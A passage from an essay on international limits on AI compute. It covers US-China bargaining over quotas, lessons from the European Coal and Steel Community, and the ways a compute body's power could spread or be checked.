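The two governments would also want different rules. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, and they agree to halve the total to 41. If each gives up half, the United States keeps 36 and China 5, which preserves the American lead in proportion. A uniform cap of 31 gives the same total, but the United States makes the whole cut and China keeps all 10. American negotiators would therefore prefer quotas based on present capacity, and the Chinese would prefer a common ceiling. A neutral body with discretion might help them compromise, but each side would worry that it favoured the other.

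Washington's view could change if it feared losing its lead, because a country that expects its rival to overtake it has good reason to accept limits while it can still shape them. American officials do not seem to expect China to overtake the United States. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

Fear of AI itself could matter more. Let $C$ be what a limit would cost a government, including lost growth and the loss of its lead, and let $D$ be the damage if humans lost control of AI. The government should accept the limit if it reduces the probability of that outcome by more than

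$$\frac{C}{D}$$

If the limit costs 3 trillion dollars and the disaster would cost 150 trillion, the limit has to reduce the risk by more than 2 percentage points to be worth its cost. Suppose it would reduce the risk by 4 points if China complied and by nothing otherwise. A government that put the chance of Chinese compliance at 40 percent would expect a reduction of only 1.6 points, so it would refuse. It would accept if better inspections raised that chance above 50 percent. Two governments could agree about the cost and still disagree about a treaty, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk.

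MIRI, which wrote the strictest draft treaty, compares such an agreement to a wartime alliance. Its 2025 paper *The Coalition* gives examples of enemies that joined forces against a greater threat, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The United States spent more than 40 percent of its GDP on the Second World War at the war's peak, which shows that states will sometimes pay enormous sums if they are frightened enough.

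MIRI acknowledges that the threat from AI might not seem clear, external or possible to defeat, which is a serious weakness in the comparison with Greece. Persian soldiers were visibly in Greece, and no Greek city expected to profit from a larger invasion. But many people who could build dangerous AI think it would make them rich and powerful, as MIRI points out.

Wartime allies have also shared out scarce supplies. Jean Monnet helped run a body that allocated merchant ships among the Allies in the First World War. He wanted some of this cooperation to continue afterwards, but the governments dissolved the body within months of the armistice. A compute body that depended on fear would struggle in any quiet period, even if its limits had caused the quiet.

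Governments that fear superintelligence also have more reason to accept a fixed ceiling on compute than a body with discretion over quotas. They want nobody to build superintelligence, and a fixed rule with inspectors would achieve that without officials deciding each year whether France or India deserves more compute.

### Threatening China into a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using the American advantage in chips as a bargaining tool. They argue that China will never agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development and should use the threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

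The threat works by making it less attractive for China to carry on without a deal. Suppose Beijing values carrying on at 50 and a mutual slowdown at 40, so it would refuse the slowdown. If throttling reduced the value of carrying on to 30, Beijing would prefer the slowdown.

However, Washington would have to be willing to drop the restrictions afterwards, and so far it has been adding to them, most recently with the licence rule for overseas data centres. The new restrictions make the threat more credible and give Washington something to trade, but Beijing might conclude that the restrictions will stay whatever it signs.

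Bessent also reports that China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips. If Beijing cares more about independence than about American chips, an offer to sell them gives less leverage. Chinese laboratories seem to want the chips more than their government does, since Moonshot expects delays without foreign computing.

China can also threaten to cut off supplies. It refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which chip factories and weapons makers need, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped bring about a trade truce with the United States. Each country can therefore hurt the other, which may be a sounder basis for an agreement than American pressure alone. But the two governments, not the body administering their agreement, would decide when to use those threats.

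### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk regularly about the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

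At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has since been slightly more forthcoming, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

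Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Salib and Goldstein think China will never accept a treaty that preserves that lead. Another meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

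None of these agreements limits compute. Neither government has to give anything up to send the other a warning, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The channel might still lead to more. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles nine years after setting up their hotline in 1963, though AI developers may not have that long.

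On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote while it chairs the G20 in 2027. Countries would commit to human oversight of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Inspectors and incident reports would be useful to a future compute body, but the compact would not set quotas. Britain can bring governments together, but it has too few chips to put pressure on the governments that matter most.

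### Everyone else

A body that could not hold the United States or China to their quotas might still have great power over other countries. Together the two have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and the United States has close ties with every country that makes the best chips. If the United States and China both supported the body, a state that it refused compute would have almost nowhere else to buy it.

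Clayton and colleagues' formula for a complete cut-off gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that compute is their hard-to-replace input, with the same values as before, and that it makes up 5 percent of each country's spending on inputs. A country that could replace some of the lost compute from sources outside the body's control would have a smaller share of its spending under threat.

| Compute the country could get elsewhere | Share of spending under threat | Fall in output after a cut-off |
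|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 21% |
| Half | 2.5% | 11% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.5% | 2% |

Most countries would be in the first row. China, which has its own chipmakers and smuggled chips, might be nearer the second, and the United States would be in the third or better. The 5 percent is well above what most countries spend on compute today, so actual losses would be smaller for now, but the gap between the rows would be similar.

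Such a body would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while inspectors check that the others do not build them. Many countries have resented that bargain for decades, but nearly all have stayed in it. They would have more reason to leave a compute treaty, because few of them wanted nuclear weapons, while almost every country wants AI.

The two leading powers would not always want to punish the same states. If each had a veto, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States could protect Japan, and China could protect Pakistan. Countries that neither power cared to defend would be the most exposed to punishment. Other countries could play the two powers against each other, as many did during the Cold War.

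Some smaller states would also have more leverage than their share of compute suggests. The Netherlands uses very little of the world's AI compute, but no one can make the best chips without Dutch machines. A body that treated it badly would risk its control over supply. The same is true of Taiwan, which might ask for security guarantees in return for enforcing the quotas. China would object to those guarantees.

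Much of the leverage over smaller states would belong to the United States and China. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's influence over the oil price comes from its own wells and would survive the end of OPEC. The body would gain some influence of its own if the two powers let its officials decide routine cases and rarely overruled them. But if it turned down Brazil's request for more compute, Brazil's president would probably appeal to the White House.

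## Could control of compute be turned into power over other matters?

A body that could turn down Brazil's request for more compute could also grant it in exchange for something unrelated to AI, such as Brazil's vote at the United Nations or a change in Brazilian tax law. The High Authority never got such a concession from a member state. A compute body would have at least five ways to extend its power, and each would work only under certain conditions.

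### Five ways for the power to spread

The simplest way would be to attach an unrelated demand to a country's quota. Brazil, for example, would have reason to agree if it valued the extra compute more than what it had to give up. This would work only if the body's officials were free to vary Brazil's quota and the members that controlled the body agreed on what to ask for. Nobody would need to state the demand openly. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that countries received more World Bank projects while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, though their loans were no larger. Their votes mattered to the governments that were the Bank's largest shareholders, so those governments probably had more of the influence than the Bank's staff did.

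The body could also favour some laboratories over others. If it approved one laboratory's training run in March and a rival's in December, the first laboratory could have the better model on sale for nine months. Without being asked, laboratories would hire the body's former officials, build data centres where its leading members wanted them, and keep their criticism to themselves. But the body would have this power only if it made decisions about individual firms. If it set national totals, each government would decide which of its own laboratories to favour.

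Inspectors would learn little of use to a competitor by counting chips, but much more by checking how a laboratory trains its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees and to assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has already started working with such evaluators. These evaluators check safety, but they could also see which new methods work, and a better method can be worth as much as a large stock of chips. The body would gain power this way only if its inspectors passed on what they saw. This happened in the 1990s, when American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

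The definition of controlled compute could also widen, from large training runs eventually to the graphics cards in home computers. To widen it, the body would need the power to change the definition without a new treaty, and a reason its members would accept. Better algorithms would provide a genuine reason, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. An official who wanted more power might therefore propose the same change as one who cared only about safety.

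The body would gain the most by exempting a laboratory of its own. Suppose it banned training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP but let its own laboratory use $10^{26}$ for safety research. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, everyone else would need

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

to match the laboratory's first model, and by then it would have trained better ones. States would have to go to the body for the best AI as well as for permission to use their chips. The body could also use its models to find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks or to plan its own negotiations. The High Authority would have been in a similar position if it had owned the only modern steelworks in Europe.

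For this to work, the laboratory would need enough chips to use its exemption, and the body would have to be free to use the models for its own purposes. The IOCCR, the proposed organisation that would control most advanced chips, would have enough chips. But it could use its best models only for limited tasks, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences, and national authorities would monitor it.

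### What the Community's treaty ruled out

The High Authority did not gain power over other matters in any of these ways, but the Treaty of Paris had blocked most of them. The Court could annul a decision that used a power for the wrong purpose. The High Authority had to keep firms' business secrets, and a firm could sue it for damages if it did not. It could not extend its control to oil unless all six governments ratified the change, and it owned no mines or steelworks. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how officials with fewer restrictions would behave.

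During the steel crisis, the Community came closest to choosing winners. Alter and Steinberg report that the Commission agreed to negotiate and distribute production limits only through EUROFER, the steelmakers' association. The Commission wanted to give the association real power, so the firms the Commission was supposed to control helped divide up the market, even though Monnet had made eliminating cartels one of the Community's chief aims. A compute body that relied on AI companies for technical knowledge could easily end up sharing its power with them too.

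The Community did take on a larger role in foreign trade. When the United States pressed Europe in the 1960s to limit its steel exports, the member states negotiated together, presumably because American retaliation could have hurt them all. They had a common opponent and could see what they would gain by cooperating.

### Haas's theory of spillover

A body's power might also spread without anyone planning it. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) used the Coal and Steel Community to argue that integrating one industry "begets its own impetus toward extension to the entire economy". He called this spillover.

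Part of the pressure is practical. A common market in coal does not work properly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so officials who want the market to work must also deal with rail charges. Leon Lindberg, who developed Haas's theory, described a chain in which governments can secure their original goal only by taking a further step, which then creates the need for another. The rest is political, as firms and unions that benefit from the new institution start taking their demands to it and support giving it more to do. Rosamond (2005) explains in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that Haas thought this could happen even among people with no particular enthusiasm for a united Europe.

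In 1957 the six governments signed treaties for a general common market, the European Economic Community, and for an atomic energy community. The treaties seemed at first to prove Haas right, but the High Authority gained almost nothing from them. The new economic community had its own Commission, with weaker powers against governments. The High Authority could withhold payments from a state that broke the rules, whereas the Commission could only ask the Court to declare that the state had failed in its obligations.

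Governments had also rejected several other steps. France turned down a defence community and a political community in 1954, and a proposal for a transport community also failed. The transport failure counts especially against Haas's theory, because discriminatory rail charges were still giving national coal and steel producers a hidden subsidy. Governments knew about the problem and chose to leave it unsolved. In the 1960s, while governments prepared to merge the three communities' institutions, the High Authority published a paper that people called its last will and testament. The governments praised the Community but continued to ignore its recommendations for steel.

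The Coal and Steel Community's Court did better than the High Authority. Governments copied its procedure for answering questions from national courts into the later treaties, and that procedure became very important to the development of EU law. If a compute treaty led to wider cooperation, the compute body might not be the institution that benefited.

The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that governments might pool technical matters but would keep control of anything that touched vital national interests, as Charles de Gaulle was then doing as president of France. Roger Hansen added that well-organised societies may be better at noticing when a new institution threatens them. The historian John Gillingham, in *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1995), treats the Community's creation as a turning point but denies that the coal and steel pool contained any mechanism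 that drove integration forward.

Haas accepted part of this criticism. In 1968 he regretted paying too little attention to national feeling. He also came to argue that spillover requires conditions including industrial economies, strong parties and interest groups, and leaders who compete for power under a democratic constitution. China does not meet the last condition, so even Haas's own account gives little reason to expect political spillover in a body run by the United States and China.

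The practical kind is more likely. As better algorithms made a ceiling on training less effective, members would come under pressure to restrict research or inference too. Governments would decide each step, as Haas's critics say. But while ministers could put up with unfair rail charges for years, because these only made some coal more expensive, governments might not feel able to put up with a dangerous model that anyone could train.

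### The case that the body would be too powerful

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to obey them, and those people can refuse. The High Authority needed French officers to collect a fine in France. A body that decided who could use AI and also ran the best AI might need far fewer people, because its systems could do much of the inspection and administration. People can leave a country and firms can change suppliers, but nobody could escape a body that controlled the world's chips. Anyone who captured it would gain all of its power at once. Governments might also hand over more than they realised, because powers that looked modest when they signed could be enormous ten years later, when far more of the economy depended on AI.

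Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, made a related objection on 13 September 2026. Amodei had just proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because it might otherwise be illegal. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez called the plan "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect, and he gives two examples of rules that protected the wrong people.

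In 1975 the American financial regulator needed reliable bond ratings and gave three agencies official status, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The regulator recognised four more agencies between 1982 and 1992, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Official status made it hard for new agencies to compete. The three remaining agencies went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

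In Gomez's other example, carmakers in Europe won an exemption from competition law in 1985 on the grounds that cars were complicated and safety mattered, so the makers should control who sold and repaired them. The ratings example fits a compute body better, since the body would also decide who qualified. Unlike the agreement among companies in Amodei's plan, the body would answer to governments, but companies could still influence it by supplying most of its experts.

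Gomez has a stake in the argument, because rules that favoured Cohere's bigger rivals would hurt the company. Cohere hopes to lead a transatlantic alternative to the largest American companies. According to Fortune (2026), it has agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that would value the combined business at around 20 billion dollars. Amodei has a stake too, because a slowdown would come while Anthropic is ahead.

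Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need to get their models certified. If certification cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion and 20% at a start-up with $100 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. Gomez's complaint about who paid the rating agencies applies to that arrangement.

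However, limits on compute could also hurt the leading companies. Quotas based on past use would preserve their advantage, while a uniform cap would hold them back and let smaller companies catch up. Amodei has since moved closer to public rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Elected lawmakers would then set the limits, though a company that helped draft the law could still shape it to suit itself.

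A more ambitious scheme shows how hard it is to limit one kind of concentration of power without creating another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports a joint project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so the scheme would have the exempt laboratory described above. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's drawbacks compared with regulated private companies, but sees an advantage over an American government project because several governments would restrain each other.

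Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding members, so the United States could block a major decision but not pass one alone. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing", and the rest would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought does not list decisions about good standing among the major ones, so the United States might be able to decide alone which countries lost that trade.

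### Would the alternative be any better?

Power over AI is already concentrated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investors with little to restrain them, and thinks this will lead to the worst possible outcomes. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Brazil has no say in these companies or in Washington, but in an international body it could at least have a vote and a court to appeal to.

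This reply is strong, but it does not show that the body would be safe. A customer turned away by the body would have nowhere else to go, whereas one turned away by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google. The body also might not replace the existing concentration, because the United States would still have most of the chips and would have a large say in the body as well. A body without rivals therefore needs stricter rules than a company that has several.

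### Rules that would limit the body

A treaty could close each of the five routes, but each rule would have a cost.

| How the power could spread | Rule that would prevent it | What the rule would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated demands | Quotas set by a published formula | No adjustment for emergencies or special needs |
| Choosing winners | A uniform cap | The United States makes most of the cuts and may refuse to join |
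| Learning secrets | Inspectors count chips and nothing else | They miss better algorithms and forbidden uses |
| Widening the definition | All members must ratify any change | The limits go out of date as algorithms improve |
| A laboratory of the body's own | No exemption from the limits | Members cannot jointly study or share stronger models |

Tradable quotas would also weaken the body's unrelated demands, because a state it had refused could buy quota from someone else. But trading suits only a limit on total compute. If firms could buy permission to exceed a ceiling on single training runs, one of them could train the kind of model the ceiling was meant to prevent. Rich states might also buy enough quota to concentrate compute again.

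Judicial review would help against several of these abuses, but courts are slow. Thyssen exceeded its steel quota in early 1981 and got its judgment in November 1983, more than two and a half years later. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 18-fold in that time. By the time a laboratory won its case, the model it wanted to train might be obsolete. Judges could let the training run go ahead while they considered the case, but then they would be taking the risk that the body had refused to take. The body might also need to show them evidence that would help someone build a dangerous model, in which case they would have to hold some hearings in secret.

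An expiry date limits how long members have to live with a mistake. The Treaty of Paris ended on schedule in 2002, as the Commission had confirmed in 1991 that it would, and hardly anyone noticed. By then, coal and steel mattered much less than they had in 1952. But rules that benefit someone powerful are more typically renewed, as the carmakers' exemption was. When it ran out in 1995, the Commission replaced it with a similar one, and loosened the carmakers' control substantially only in 2002.

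Forethought proposes replacing its interim treaty within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the members might be unable to manage without the project, in which case the date would give them little protection. An expiry date on a plain compute limit would create a different problem, because companies could stockpile chips for the day the limit ended.

Members that wanted a joint laboratory could divide control of it. Forethought suggests encrypting the project's models and giving each founding member part of the key, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but an American government that seized them could not use the models without the others' consent. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If any one of them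 could use the switches alone, New Zealand could halt a project that might cost a trillion dollars. This power would be a strong safeguard against an American takeover, but New Zealand could also use it as a powerful threat.

### The same limit with and without discretion

Suppose four states share a limit of 120 units of compute, and each has enough chips to use 60. Each state values permission to use a unit at 2 billion dollars for units between 20 and 30, and at 1 billion for units above 30.

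Under a fixed formula, every state gets 30 units whatever it does. Under case-by-case allocation, the treaty guarantees each state 20, and officials decide who gets the remaining 40. If they give everyone 10 more, each state again ends up with 30. But now each state knows that it could have had only 20. It would therefore accept demands that cost it up to

$$10 \times 2 = 20 \text{ billion dollars}$$

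to get the extra 10 units. The body could demand as much from all four states, worth up to 80 billion dollars in total, even though each state would end up with no more compute than under the formula. It could also carry out its threat easily, because the other three would be glad to take whatever the fourth lost.

| Arrangement | If the state agrees | If it refuses | Most the body could demand |
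|---|---|---|---|
| Officials allocate 40 units | 30 units | 20 units | $20 billion |
| The same, but states can trade at $1.2 billion a unit | 30 units | 20 units, plus 10 bought for $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Officials allocate only 8 units | 30 units | 28 units | $4 billion |
| Fixed formula | 30 units | 30 units | Nothing |

The third arrangement may be a sensible compromise. It guarantees each state 28 units and keeps 8 in reserve, so the body could still help a state that suddenly needed more compute, for example to deal with an epidemic.

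Even the fixed formula would leave the body some leverage if it could punish cheating. An inspector who could make a state lose all 30 units by falsely accusing it would have more power over that state than an official with 8 units to give away. States would need a court to review those accusations even if they had agreed on every number in the formula.
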